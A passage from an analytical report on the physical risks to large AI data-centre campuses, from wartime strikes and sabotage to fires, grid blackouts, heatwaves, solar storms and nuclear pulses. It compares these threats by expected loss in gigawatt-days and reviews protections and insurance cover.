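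Delaney is one of the few people to put numbers on the threat. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it mounts attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and if it does so, a 60% chance that the United States backs down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described.

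The last step matters less for a data centre, because the attacks come before the United States decides whether to back down. The relevant estimate is therefore 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. It is one researcher's judgement, has no time limit, and includes attacks that never physically damage a site.

Converting the 42% into a risk for the reference campus requires further assumptions. If it applies to the next ten years, a quarter of such campaigns include physical attacks on data centres, and half of those hit the campus, the chance of a hit is 0.42 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 5.3% over the decade, or about 0.5% a year. If each hit closed the whole campus for six months, the expected annual loss would be about 1 gigawatt-day. The three added figures are invented, and changing any of them could easily alter the result tenfold.

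Even a correct average of the yearly risk could mislead, because the risk may be concentrated in a single year. If all of it fell in the year when a rival believed the campus was training a decisive model, the chance of a hit would be 5.3% in that year and zero in the other nine. The expected loss for that year would be nearly 10 gigawatt-days, although the building and its defences had not changed. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that competition between the United States and China will intensify as developers approach human-level general AI, which is another reason not to treat the yearly risk as constant.

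Data centres that train no advanced models can also become targets. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that more than half of US government agencies are adopting AI agents, which act without a person directing each step. It argues that this makes the data centres running the agents more attractive targets. A rival might also be unable to tell training sites from other data centres, and attack both.

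Poor information security could lower the risk of a physical attack, because a rival that can steal a model can keep up without destroying the site that trained it. However, Harris and Harris describe a scenario in which China steals what it needs and then sabotages the American project to finish ahead of it.

War would change the estimated risk of attack most. Delaney considers attacks on American AI sites less far-fetched if the United States and China are already fighting over Taiwan. That would also be the worst time to lose a data centre campus, because replacement chips might not arrive for years. According to Harris and Harris, Taiwan had nearly all of the chipmaker TSMC's capacity for packaging AI chips in early 2025.

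## The threats compared on one scale

Everyday faults stop data centres far more often than attacks, heatwaves or solar storms do. The losses from these faults are the baseline for judging the other threats, because a rare event matters to an operator only if it adds noticeably to those losses.

### Ordinary outages and fires

Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026), in *Annual outage analysis 2026*, report that half of the operators in an Uptime Institute survey had suffered an outage with a noticeable impact in the past three years. About one operator in 20 had a serious or severe one, which typically means financial losses and damage to its reputation. At constant yearly rates, these shares correspond to

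1 − 0.50^(1/3) = 21% and 1 − 0.95^(1/3) = 1.7%

a year. Both are rates per organisation, and many organisations run several sites. If the average operator had three sites that failed independently (an invented number), the 21% would become about 7% a year for each site.

Public reports give a rate about a tenth of the survey's 1.7%. Donnellan and colleagues expect 10 to 20 serious or severe outages to make the news worldwide each year, or 0.1–0.2% per site across roughly 12,000 data centres. The true rate per site is probably in between, because the survey counts organisations rather than sites and many outages never reach the press.

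Software or configuration errors caused four of the ten severe public outages of 2025 that Donnellan and colleagues list, and ransomware caused three. The other three had physical causes, two of them fires and one a cooling failure. Within data centres, however, power problems were the most common cause of the latest impactful outages, at 45%. About 55% of publicly reported outages ended within 12 hours, but the share lasting more than 48 hours rose for the second year in a row.

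The Uptime Institute's *Improving outage trends mask growing risks* (Donnellan et al., 2026) reports that the total number of outages is still rising, but the rate per data centre or per megawatt is falling. The report does not yet cover AI sites, so the improvement may not apply to them. It notes that companies built some large training sites quickly and with little redundancy, though newer ones seem to have more. Equipment shortages have also led some owners to buy second-hand parts or use suppliers with no track record in data centres.

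Statistics on fires are poorer. The Energy Incident Register, a public database, listed 8 fires and power failures at data centres in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 19 so far in 2026, according to ServerNews' *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло*. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* also reported the increase. But the register relies on published reports, and its total later grew from 93 incidents to 174. Only three of the added incidents dated from 2024 or later, so the original count had missed most incidents from before 2024.

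Of the first 93 incidents, 18 were major fires or overheating events. If the same share applied to the 20 incidents of 2025, about four were major that year, an annual rate of 0.03% per data centre. Major incidents can be very damaging. In 2025, a battery fire at a South Korean government site permanently destroyed hundreds of terabytes of data.

### Warning, reach and recovery

| Threat | Warning | Sites hit together | Equipment destroyed | Recovery | Main evidence |
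|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime strike | Sometimes weeks of rising risk | Several, often with one owner | Often | Weeks to many months | Short record from two wars |
| Sabotage of power supply | Usually none | Those on the same supply | Cables or transformers | Days; years without a spare transformer | Short record, mostly of other customers |
| Extreme heat | Days | Several in a region | Rarely | About a day | Long weather record, few outages |
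| Grid fault | None | Dozens | No | Minutes to hours | Short record with good measurements |
| Solar storm | 18 hours to four days | Several regions | A few transformers, possibly many | Hours to days; years for a transformer | Long record of smaller storms, models of extreme ones |
| HEMP | Perhaps a political crisis | Much of a country | Controllers and relays, perhaps more | Days to a year or more | Tests from 1962, laboratory tests, models |
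| Peacetime attack by a rival state | Perhaps threats | One site or several companies' sites | Depends on the method | Hours to many months | Judgement |

The warning time for solar storms comes from the National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026). A heatwave forecast is more useful to an operator than a solar storm forecast because it gives the expected temperature days ahead, while a solar storm's strength remains uncertain until shortly before it arrives.

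The evidence is strongest for events that stop a site for hours and weakest for those that could stop many sites for months. Even the record of sabotage is incomplete. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) notes that companies rarely report physical intrusions at US data centres because no rule requires them to.

### Expected loss for the reference campus

For the reference campus, a 1% yearly chance of a ten-day total outage means an expected loss of 0.01 × 1 × 10 = 0.1 gigawatt-days a year. A 2% yearly chance of losing half the capacity for 180 days means an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × 180 = 1.8 gigawatt-days a year.

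The next table applies the same calculation to an inland campus, far from any war and at roughly the geomagnetic latitude of Ohio. Each cell gives a low, a central and a high value. Figures in italics are assumptions, and the others come from sources or are calculated from sourced figures. The campus has no generators for its computing load, except in the low case for grid blackouts.

| Threat | Yearly probability (%) | Share of campus out (%) | Days out | Expected annual loss (gigawatt-days) |
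|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failure | *7* / 21 / *50* | *10* / *50* / *100* | *0.2* / 0.5 / 2 | 0.001 / 0.05 / 1.0 |
| Major fire | 0.03 / *0.26* / *1* | *12.5* / *12.5* / *25* | *90* / 308 / *540* | 0.003 / 0.10 / 1.4 |
| Grid blackout | *2* / *10* / 45 | *40* / *100* / *100* | *0.1* / 0.53 / *3* | 0.001 / 0.05 / 1.4 |
| Extreme heat | *1* / 5.6 / *20* | *10* / *50* / *100* | *0.25* / 0.77 / *3* | <0.001 / 0.02 / 0.6 |
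| Sabotage of power supply | *0.05* / *0.5* / *1* | *10* / *25* / *50* | 4.3 / 27 / 896 | <0.001 / 0.03 / 4.5 |
| Attack by a state | *0.001* / *0.05* / *0.5* | *10* / *50* / *100* | *30* / 231 / *365* | <0.001 / 0.06 / 1.8 |
| Solar storm: blackout | *0.03* / *0.2* / *1* | *75* / *75* / *100* | 0.38 / 6 / *14* | <0.001 / 0.01 / 0.14 |
| Solar storm: transformer destroyed | *0.001* / 0.011 / 0.13 | *25* / *25* / *50* | 365 / 896 / 1,460 | 0.001 / 0.02 / 0.95 |
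| HEMP | *0.005* / *0.025* / *0.12* | *100* / *100* / *100* | *14* / *90* / *365* | 0.001 / 0.02 / 0.44 |

The central values add up to about 0.37 gigawatt-days a year before rounding, the same as nine hours with the whole campus out.

The figures for ordinary failures use the Uptime Institute's survey and its 12-hour and 48-hour marks. The central value for fire assumes eight buildings, each with the 0.03% rate from the fire register, and a repair time equal to the average wait for switchgear. POWER's *THE BIG PICTURE (Infographic)* cites J.D. Power's finding that 45% of US utility customers had had at least one power outage by mid-2025, and that the longest averaged 12.8 hours. A campus connected to high-voltage lines should lose power less often, so the central value for grid outages is 10%.

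The duration for heat comes from the Google outage in London, the one for sabotage from the repairs in Berlin and at Metcalf, and the one for state attack from the Bahrain region's outage up to mid-November. The high estimate for the probability of a state attack is based on Delaney's estimates and the assumptions added earlier, and the central estimate is a tenth of it.

The central probability for the transformer combines the probability of a hundred-year storm with the 1.1% damage rate. The high value instead uses Kappenman's estimate of 300 transformers at risk. Rico and Cheeppensuk's *Insuring Solar Storms* puts the number of extra-high-voltage transformers in the United States at more than 2,300, so 300 is about 13% of the total. The HEMP probabilities start from forecasters' estimates of nuclear war.

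This comparison omits floods, hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes because their risk depends so much on the exact location. In the invented riverside example, flooding alone had an expected loss of 0.30 gigawatt-days a year, which would rank it first. American Security Project cites the analytics firm First Street's finding that 79% of 97 data centre markets are exposed to acute climate hazards, but this doesn't help in choosing a probability for one site.

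### How far the ranking can be trusted

Fire ranks first in the central case, but its lead means little because the central values differ by a factor of about ten, while the range within each row covers a factor of several hundred or more. Moving one input to its high value puts six of the other eight rows above fire, while extreme heat and the solar blackout stay below it.

The extreme values in each row are less likely than they look, because they require all three inputs to be high or low at once. Suppose each high value has a 10% chance of being exceeded, the inputs are independent, and their errors follow lognormal curves. For a state attack, the high values are 10, 2 and 1.58 times the central ones. The combined factor is then

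e^√((ln 10)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 1.58)²) = 11.6

rather than 10 × 2 × 1.58 = 31.6. The upper estimate falls from 1.8 gigawatt-days a year to about 0.67, still more than six times the central value for fire.

Sabotage has the largest high value, 4.5, again because of the wait for a new transformer. With a 27-day repair and the other inputs unchanged, the value would be 0.14.

An operator can also calculate how high a probability must be before it affects the ranking. A state attack that disables half the campus for 231 days costs 115.5 gigawatt-days. Its expected loss exceeds that of fire if its yearly probability is above

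0.10 / 115.5 = 0.09%

or about once in 1,150 years. Nobody can measure a probability that small, but an operator may still be able to judge whether its own risk is clearly above or below it. A site near a current war is clearly above it.

### Three locations

The next table repeats the calculation with central values for three sites. For the site within range of a war, the yearly probability of a strike is 5.7%, taken from the earlier estimate, which assumed 600 data centres within reach of the fighting. The chance of a blackout as long as Berlin's is set at 50% for this site, because armies also attack power grids, and the probability of HEMP is set at ten times the peacetime value.

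The high-latitude site is on poorly conducting rock at 60° geomagnetic latitude, in a country at peace. Rico and Cheeppensuk quote a 2013 estimate by Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that storms like the one that blacked out Quebec occur about once every 50 years. The table therefore uses a 2% yearly chance of a solar blackout. The transformer's assumed chance of failure is ten times that at the inland site, because the currents are about three times as strong. The chance of extreme heat is 1%.

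| Threat | Inland, at peace | Within range of a war | High geomagnetic latitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failure | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Major fire | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Grid blackout | 0.05 | 2.2 | 0.05 |
| Extreme heat | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Sabotage of power supply | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Attack by a state | 0.06 | 6.6 | 0.06 |
| Solar storm, both kinds of loss | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
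| HEMP | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Total (gigawatt-days a year) | 0.37 | 9.2 | 0.66 |

War changes the ranking most. Strikes account for more than 70% of the total at the exposed site, and that site's total is about 25 times the inland site's. Strikes would still rank first if their probability were a third of the assumed 5.7% and the blackout risk fell in proportion. A site in range of a possible war, rather than an actual one, falls between the two columns. If the chance of war breaking out were 5% a year, the site's expected loss from strikes would be about 0.33 gigawatt-days a year, more than three times its expected loss from fire.

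The high-latitude result is less certain. If the transformer were only three times as likely to fail as at the inland site, the total for solar storms would be 0.16, still above fire. If the blackout also lasted nine hours instead of six days, the total would drop to 0.08 and fire would rank first again. Quebec's grid now has equipment that blocks GIC on its long lines, so the 0.34 is probably too high for a site there.

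### All the large AI sites in a country

A government cares more about how much computing the country loses at once than about any one campus. Suppose the country has twenty reference campuses like the inland one, and enough spare capacity to replace 2 gigawatts. The number of campuses each event hits together is an assumption, and all the other figures follow from the central values above.

If each campus has a yearly probability *p* and an event hits *m* campuses together, the country has 20*p*/*m* such events a year. Each takes out *m* × *s* gigawatts, where *s* is the share of each campus lost, and lasts *d* days. The expected loss that the spare capacity cannot cover is

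(20*p*/*m*) × (*m* × *s* − 2) × *d*

or zero if the event takes out less than 2 gigawatts.

| Threat | Campuses hit together | Average time between events | Capacity lost per event (GW) | All losses (gigawatt-days a year) | Losses beyond the spare 2 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failure | 1 | 3 months | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Major fire | 1 | 19 years | 0.125 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Grid blackout | 4 | 2 years | 4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
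| Extreme heat | 4 | 3.6 years | 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Sabotage of power supply | 1 | 10 years | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Attack by a state | 10 | 1,000 years | 5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Solar storm: blackout | 10 | 250 years | 7.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Solar storm: transformer destroyed | 1 | 450 years | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| HEMP | 20 | 4,000 years | 20 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Fire causes the largest total loss but no national shortage, because another site can take over the work. All the loss that other sites cannot cover comes from four kinds of event that hit many campuses at once, and three of those have the weakest evidence of all the threats compared. A country can therefore have good statistics on data centre outages and still know very little about its risk of a serious shortage.

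The grid blackout is the exception, because recent disturbances at least indicate how many sites one fault can affect. pv magazine's *Flexing their intelligence* (2026) reports that Wannie Park, whose startup works with data centres, was surprised only that events like the July 2026 disconnection in Virginia are not more common.

Even if a solar storm destroyed 13% of transformers, Kappenman's figure, it would add little to the shortage. It would ruin a transformer at two or three of the twenty campuses and take out about 0.65 gigawatts, well within the spare capacity, provided the grid itself kept working. The shortage would be much larger if the destroyed transformers were on the lines that supply all the campuses.

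The assumed 2 gigawatts of spare capacity affects the results more than any other figure in the table. AI companies tend to use the computing they have, so the real reserve may be close to zero. In that case, the uncovered loss rises from 1.8 to 7.5 gigawatt-days a year, and fire again ranks first.

### The UK's National Risk Register

The UK government publishes a ranking of 95 risks and scenarios, from pandemics to attacks on infrastructure. Officials score each one from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). They assess a reasonable worst case, meaning the worst plausible version of an event once the most unlikely extremes are excluded. A pandemic and the failure of the water supply rank highest, according to *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) by BCI, a business continuity association.

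Likelihood scores cover the next five years for accidents and natural hazards but two for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. The last column below converts these scores into yearly probabilities. All four entries have an impact score of 4, or "significant".

| Entry in the register | Likelihood | Period | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe space weather | 5–25% | 5 years | 1.0–5.6% |
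| National disruption to data infrastructure | 5–25% | 5 years | 1.0–5.6% |
| High temperatures and heatwave | 1–5% | 5 years | 0.2–1.0% |
| Conventional attacks on infrastructure | 1–5% | 2 years | 0.5–2.5% |

Heatwaves and attacks on infrastructure occupy the same cell of the government's matrix, but the yearly probability of an attack is about two and a half times as high because the matrix uses a different period for each threat.

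The register ranks space weather above heatwaves, although the two cost the inland campus about the same. Much of the difference arises because the register considers harm to the whole country, while the campus ranking covers a single site. The National Audit Office expects a severe solar storm to disrupt air travel for several weeks and cause localised power cuts in the UK. UKRI's *UK strengthens defenses against severe solar storms* cites a 2022 estimate of £9 billion for the economic impact. Most data centres could keep running through cancelled flights and power cuts elsewhere.

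The register's heatwave entry describes a heatwave much worse than the day that shut down Google's London site. The Met Office's estimate implies about a 5.6% chance each year of another 40°C day, at least five times the register's figure. An operator that used the register alone would underestimate how often heat might test its cooling.

The register also suggests a higher risk from HEMP. It puts the likelihood of a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve the UK or its allies at 1–5%. Even spread over five years, that is 0.2–1.0% a year, about four times the forecasters' range of 0.05–0.24% used for the HEMP row. The forecasters answered a narrower question, about a conflict that kills more than 10 million people. If the register's figure were the better one to use, the expected loss from HEMP at the inland campus would rise to about 0.09 gigawatt-days a year, close to that from fire.

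Both approaches rank failures of digital systems highly. The 2026 register added entries for disruption to data infrastructure, cyber attacks on it, and wider failures of digital systems, such as the global IT outage of July 2024.

### Why multiplying two scores can mislead

Organisations often multiply a likelihood score by an impact score and colour the result from green to red. The product is not an expected loss, because the scores are labels for ranges. The Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), a local version of the national ranking, uses five likelihood bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. From one middle band to the next, the score rises by one, but the probability rises about fivefold.

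The next table scores yearly probabilities using those likelihood bands, and scores impact in fivefold bands too. A loss of 1–5 gigawatt-days scores 2, 5–25 scores 3, 25–125 scores 4 and 125–625 scores 5. The events and probabilities are invented.

| Event | Yearly probability | Loss (gigawatt-days) | Likelihood × impact | Expected annual loss (gigawatt-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short outage | 6% | 1.2 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 0.07 |
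| Damaged hall | 3% | 6 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 0.18 |
| Transformer beyond repair | 0.9% | 224 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 2.0 |
| Closure of the whole campus | 0.15% | 600 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 0.9 |

The closure has the lowest product but the second-highest expected annual loss, about thirteen times that of the short outage. Products of 8, 9 and 10 look nearly equal, but the corresponding expected losses differ by a factor of 28.

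The scores behave like exponents, so adding them would make more sense than multiplying them. The sums here are 6, 6, 7 and 6, which puts the transformer first and ties the other three. Sums are still crude, because two events in the same cell can differ fivefold in probability and fivefold in loss, and so by up to 25 times in expected loss. More precise scores don't solve the problem. The American Security Project cites a NERC assessment that scored insider threats to the power grid 3.75 for likelihood and 4.67 for impact, but the product, 17.5, has no clear unit.

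The result also depends on how the analyst divides the risks. A 6% yearly chance of an outage scores 4 for likelihood. If the analyst splits that risk into six causes of about 1% each, none scores more than 3, although the site is no safer. The national register lists tidal, river and surface-water flooding separately, so no single entry gives the likelihood of flooding as a whole.

The labels used for risks can also confuse readers. The government's guide describes a 5–25% likelihood as "High", while Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports the label for that range as "highly unlikely". The magazine also reports that a "moderate" impact can mean up to 200 deaths and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds.

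A matrix is a reasonable way to sort 95 risks that threaten lives, money and security in different ways, because they have no common unit. But a data centre operator can measure its threats in gigawatt-days, and loses information by converting those figures into scores.

### What insurers cover

Insurers must price these risks or refuse them, so their policies are another check on the ranking. A standard commercial property policy pays for damage from fire and most weather, and for income lost during repairs. It generally excludes war and nuclear explosions. Owners can buy separate cover for terrorism and political violence, but insurers may raise the price or stop offering it once a conflict begins.

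Solar storms fall between the two. Rico and Cheeppensuk, two actuaries giving their personal views, write that standard policies do not explicitly exclude them. If a storm caused a surge that started a fire, the policy would pay for the damage and the lost income. But cover for lost income usually requires physical damage to the insured property, so the owner of a campus idled by a blackout might receive nothing. Owners can add cover for off-site power failures, up to a limit well below the value of the policy.

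A policy for the reference campus may therefore cover a fire better than it covers several other events with a similar expected loss. It would probably pay if a storm destroyed the campus's own transformer, but much less if the utility owned the transformer, even though the chips would be idle for just as long.

Rico and Cheeppensuk suggest insurance policies that pay when a geomagnetic storm reaches a set strength, whether or not it damages the insured building. One example pays if the Kp index, a measure of magnetic disturbance from 0 to 9, is at least 3 but below 9. The upper limit protects the insurer from having to pay many customers at once, but it would leave those customers without cover in the most dangerous storms. A policy that covered the strongest storms could pay customers who had lost nothing. The storm of May 2024 reached the top of the scale, and the North American grid still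 served all its customers.

There is no standard catastrophe model for solar storms, and the exposure measure that Rico and Cheeppensuk propose may not suit data centres. It would count only the value of connected electrical equipment. At the reference campus, that would include most of the $26 billion of servers and networking, which a solar storm is unlikely to damage. The transformer that a storm might destroy is worth a tiny fraction of that amount.

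Shared causes raise the price of insurance even if the expected loss stays the same. Suppose servers last five years and buildings twenty. The reference campus then depreciates by about $16 million a day, so a lost gigawatt-day costs at least that much. Suppose also that an insurer covers twenty campuses, each with a 1% yearly chance of a ten-day outage. It keeps enough capital to pay all claims in 99.9% of years, and its investors want an 8% annual return on that capital.

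| | Independent outages | One cause stops all twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $32 million | $32 million |
| Capital needed | $320 million, for two outages | $3.2 billion, for twenty |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $26 million | $256 million |
| Lowest premium for all twenty | $58 million | $288 million |

The premium is five times as high when one cause can stop every campus, and the insurer might still refuse cover. The concern extends beyond solar storms. XDI's *Global Datacentres Report 2026* cites a 2026 Swiss Re Institute paper on how insured value accumulates in data centres.

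A high premium or an exclusion is not evidence that an event is likely. Insurers exclude war partly because it can produce many claims at once and partly because they cannot reliably estimate its probability. Insurance prices are also a poor guide to the risk of depending on other companies' systems. Donnellan and colleagues report that only about 40% of operators include that risk in their own assessments, and that 18% of organisations insure against outages at their cloud providers.

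## Which protections work against which threats

No protection covers every threat. For example, a spare transformer doesn't help after a fire in a server hall, nor does a drone net in a heatwave. The table shows what each measure could do for the reference campus.

| Protection | Strike, sabotage or fire on site | Grid blackout | Cooling failure | Solar storm | HEMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant copies of data | Saves the work but not the chips | Rarely needed | Rarely needed | Rarely needed | Saves the work if the copy is outside the affected area |
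| Spare computing elsewhere | Restores service | Restores service | Restores service | Helps if the other site still has power | Helps only outside the affected area |
| Generators and fuel | Help if only the grid connection is lost | Help until fuel runs out | Help if a power cut stopped the cooling | Help in a blackout | Help if their controls survive |
| Spare transformer | Helps if a transformer is lost | Helps if a transformer is lost | No effect | Helps if a transformer is lost | Helps if a transformer is lost |
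| GIC-blocking devices | No effect | No effect | No effect | Protect transformers and voltage | Protect against the slow part, E3 |
| Surge protection and shielding | No effect | Little effect | No effect | Little effect | Protect against the fast part, E1 |
| Screens, burial and air defence | Reduce damage or the chance of a hit | No effect | No effect | No effect | Burial weakens E1 |

Ride-through, which grid operators are starting to require, mainly protects the grid and its other customers.

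### Copies of data and spare computing

Copying data to a distant region is the cheapest protection. A trillion-weight model's 12-terabyte checkpoint takes 16 minutes to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link and costs about $240 a month to store, at a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte. The copy has to be far enough away that the same war or storm can't reach both sites, which wasn't true of Amazon's zones in the Gulf.

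The law can prevent customers from moving their work abroad. *When data centres become targets*, by Jabbour of the World Economic Forum, describes an insurance platform in the UAE that needed regulators' approval to do so after the March strikes, because insurance data must stay in the country. Jabbour suggests letting data cross borders temporarily in defined emergencies. Customers would benefit most if regulators agreed the terms in advance, since the Bahrain region failed within weeks of the first strike.

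Every copy of a model is also another place to steal it from. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, published by the AI policy research institute IAPS, notes that a model's size makes it hard to smuggle out unnoticed, but that a thief could easily use it. An operator can encrypt the distant copy and keep the key elsewhere, as long as the key would survive a fire at the original site.

Spare computing capacity costs much more than a copy of the data. The Ukrainian hosting company MiroHost had in effect doubled its capacity in case of an attack, but many cloud customers have no such reserve. According to Interfax-Ukraine, Doug Madory of the security company Infoblox told Scientific American that cloud providers already let customers spread work across regions, but many customers don't because of the cost and complexity.

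An AI developer has a cheaper option, because training can be paused. Suppose it has two equal sites, each using half its chips to answer users and half to train models. If one site fails, the other can pause training and serve all the users, who may notice little. No chips are normally idle. But training stops for as long as the outage lasts, and the surviving site must already hold the current models.

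### Training one model at several sites

Developers can now split a very large training run between a few distant sites if enough fibre connects them. Usually, each site holds a complete copy of the model and processes different data. After every step, the sites average the changes to the model that they have calculated.

For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, one such update is 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. Sending it takes 1.6 seconds at 10 terabits per second and 160 seconds at 0.1 terabits per second. If each step needs 20 seconds of computing, the fast link causes little delay, but the slow one leaves the chips idle nearly 90% of the time. Distance adds little delay, since light crosses 1,000 kilometres of fibre in about 5 milliseconds.

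The sites can also exchange updates less often. If they exchange them every 50 steps, the slow link leaves the chips idle only 14% of the time. Google researchers tested such a method in 2025 on models of up to 10 billion weights, a hundredth of the size in this example. It is less certain that the method works equally well at the largest scale.

Companies have already begun to spread AI training across more than one site. Google trained its Gemini 2.5 models, released in 2025, on chips in several data centres that exchanged updates at every training step. In November 2025, Microsoft announced a dedicated network linking its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 1,000 kilometres apart, to train models together. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about two dozen sites, connected by thousands of kilometres of fibre, could share a 10-gigawatt training run.

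*Guerre en Iran*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, warns that dispersing an AI cluster reduces its performance because the chips must be close together. This applies to chips that share one copy of a model, which exchange data many times within each step. Distance matters much less between complete copies at different sites.

Splitting a training run across sites makes it more resilient only if the software can continue without one of them. Losing one of five equal sites would then slow the run by a fifth. If the software needs all five, an outage at any of them stops the whole run, so five sites that each fail four times a year would cause about 20 interruptions a year, compared with four at a single site.

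### Generators, fuel and spare transformers

Generators that can carry the whole load would cover most grid outages. The central estimate for the inland campus was one 13-hour blackout every ten years. Two days of fuel would easily last that long, but it would not last through a blackout as long as Berlin's.

An on-site gas-fired power station is not always a backup independent of the grid. In February 2021, freezing weather in Texas cut gas production and electricity supply at the same time.

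On-site generation also adds equipment that fire, floods or an attack can destroy. The IEA puts the lead time for gas turbines at five years, which is longer than the average wait for a transformer. A campus with no grid connection is safe from a distant cable fire, but damage to its own power station could stop it for years. Having both a grid connection and on-site generation is safer, as long as each can run the essential load alone.

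A spare transformer can cut the wait for a replacement from years to weeks. It must match the original's voltages and power rating. The largest units weigh hundreds of tonnes, so moving a spare may require special transport. If the spare is stored beside the original, one fire could destroy both.

Several sites can share a spare transformer. Suppose twenty campuses each have a 0.1% yearly chance of losing a transformer beyond repair, one spare would fit any of them, and replacing it after use takes 128 weeks. The spare would be available for about 95% of failures, at a twentieth of what each campus would pay for its own. Sharing works only if the failures are independent. A solar storm that destroyed 13% of transformers, the high case in the comparison above, would leave two or three campuses needing the same spare.

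New US rules could make spares harder to buy. An executive order of 26 August 2026 allows the Department of Energy to block or restrict some foreign-made grid equipment on security grounds, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026). The order does not ban all imports, and the department had not decided which equipment it would cover. But imports made up an estimated 80% of US power transformer supply in 2025, so even a narrow restriction could lengthen the wait for transformers.

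### Devices against solar storms and nuclear pulses

A GIC-blocking device puts a capacitor in a transformer's earth connection. The capacitor stops the nearly steady current from a geomagnetic storm but lets the grid's alternating current pass. The device also needs a bypass for the large current that flows to earth during a short circuit, which adds another part that can fail.

Blocking the current at one transformer can push more of it through neighbouring transformers. In transformers whose high-voltage and low-voltage windings are joined, some current can also pass from one line to another without reaching the earth connection. The grid operator therefore has to plan where the blocking devices go. Hydro-Québec's line capacitors work on the same principle, but no storm as strong as the one in 1989 has tested them.

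E1, the fast part of a nuclear pulse, needs different protection. EPRI's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Hardening Pilot Projects* describes trials at 19 American substations. Engineers added surge protectors and filters, replaced metal signal cables with optical fibre, and improved the shielding of cables and control buildings.

By November 2020, only one of the 19 projects was in service, a shielded control system built by the Houston utility CenterPoint Energy. In laboratory tests, the system withstood electromagnetic pulses of 50 kilovolts per metre, twice the Department of Energy's assessed threat level. EPRI wanted the trials to produce realistic cost figures, but the November 2020 update doesn't include any.

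A data centre could protect its outdoor cooling and generator controllers in the same way. Surge protectors and fibre are ordinary products, and surge protectors also help against lightning. Shielding every hall to the military standard would be much harder to justify.

### Screens, burial and air defence

Most data centre security is designed to keep intruders out and offers little protection from the air. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute suggests screens around generators and ventilation equipment, and nets to block the view of reconnaissance drones. Radar, cameras and radio sensors can detect an approaching drone, but they cannot stop it. Jamming fails against newer drones that send and receive no control signals.

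Russia has tried nets, metal barriers and smoke screens. In a leaked document, the oil company Rosneft acknowledged that many such defences could not guarantee safety from explosions or debris (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*). These defences might still reduce the damage from a near miss like the one in Bahrain.

Roman Chustuzian, an investment director at the Russian firm KAMA FLOW, argues that shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate connections are worth adding even if they raise a site's cost by 5–10%. According to the Russian news agency SIA, he compares this added cost with losing 87% of the site's value and months of downtime. His comparison does not account for how likely a strike is.

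If these measures prevented 30% of the damage (an invented figure), then at the site within range of a war, where the chance of a strike is 5.7% a year, they would save 0.057 × 0.87 × 0.30 = 1.5% of the site's value each year. They would pay for themselves there in three to seven years. At the inland campus, where the chance is 0.05% a year, even the cheapest version would take nearly 400 years to pay for itself.

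Burying a data centre protects its chips better than it protects the service they provide. A 1-gigawatt site underground must still release 1 gigawatt of heat into the air or water, and its power has to come from outside. An attacker who can't reach the servers may still stop them by damaging cooling or power equipment on the surface. Oleksandr Olshansky, MiroHost's president, considers deep burial unrealistic and prefers two copies to one well-protected copy.

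### The redesign of the UAE's AI campus

The UAE is reportedly combining most of these measures. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, officials began reviewing the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi soon after Iran's first attacks on the Gulf. The campus was originally planned as a single site of 26 square kilometres, but four people familiar with the project said it would now probably become a network of data centres across the country.

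Officials are also considering building some sites underground and putting the most sensitive data inside mountains. The redesign includes interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. The first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, is expected to go ahead with some changes.

All six of Reuters' sources were anonymous, and Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to approval or how it would affect costs. G42, which leads the project, said work was proceeding as planned and the details were under continuous review. That statement is consistent with the report, since the first phase can continue while the rest changes.

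Dispersal reduces the largest possible loss but creates more sites to guard. Suppose a war has a 50% chance of closing any given site, whatever its size, and strikes on different sites are independent.

| Layout | Expected capacity lost | Chance of losing all 5 GW | Chance of losing at least one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 5-gigawatt site | 2.5 GW | 50% | 50% |
| Five 1-gigawatt sites | 2.5 GW | 3% | 97% |
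| Five sites, each with weaker air defence and a 60% chance of closure | 3.0 GW | 8% | 99% |

Even with weaker air defence, dispersal makes a total loss much less likely, although the expected loss rises. The benefit shrinks if the attacker can strike all five sites in one campaign. Small sites also don't help if they share a substation or gas pipeline.

### What a spare transformer is worth

An operator should pay no more each year for a protection than the value of the gigawatt-days of loss it is expected to prevent that year.

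A large contract gives an approximate price. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years, at sites with 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. If all of that capacity were available throughout, the price would be

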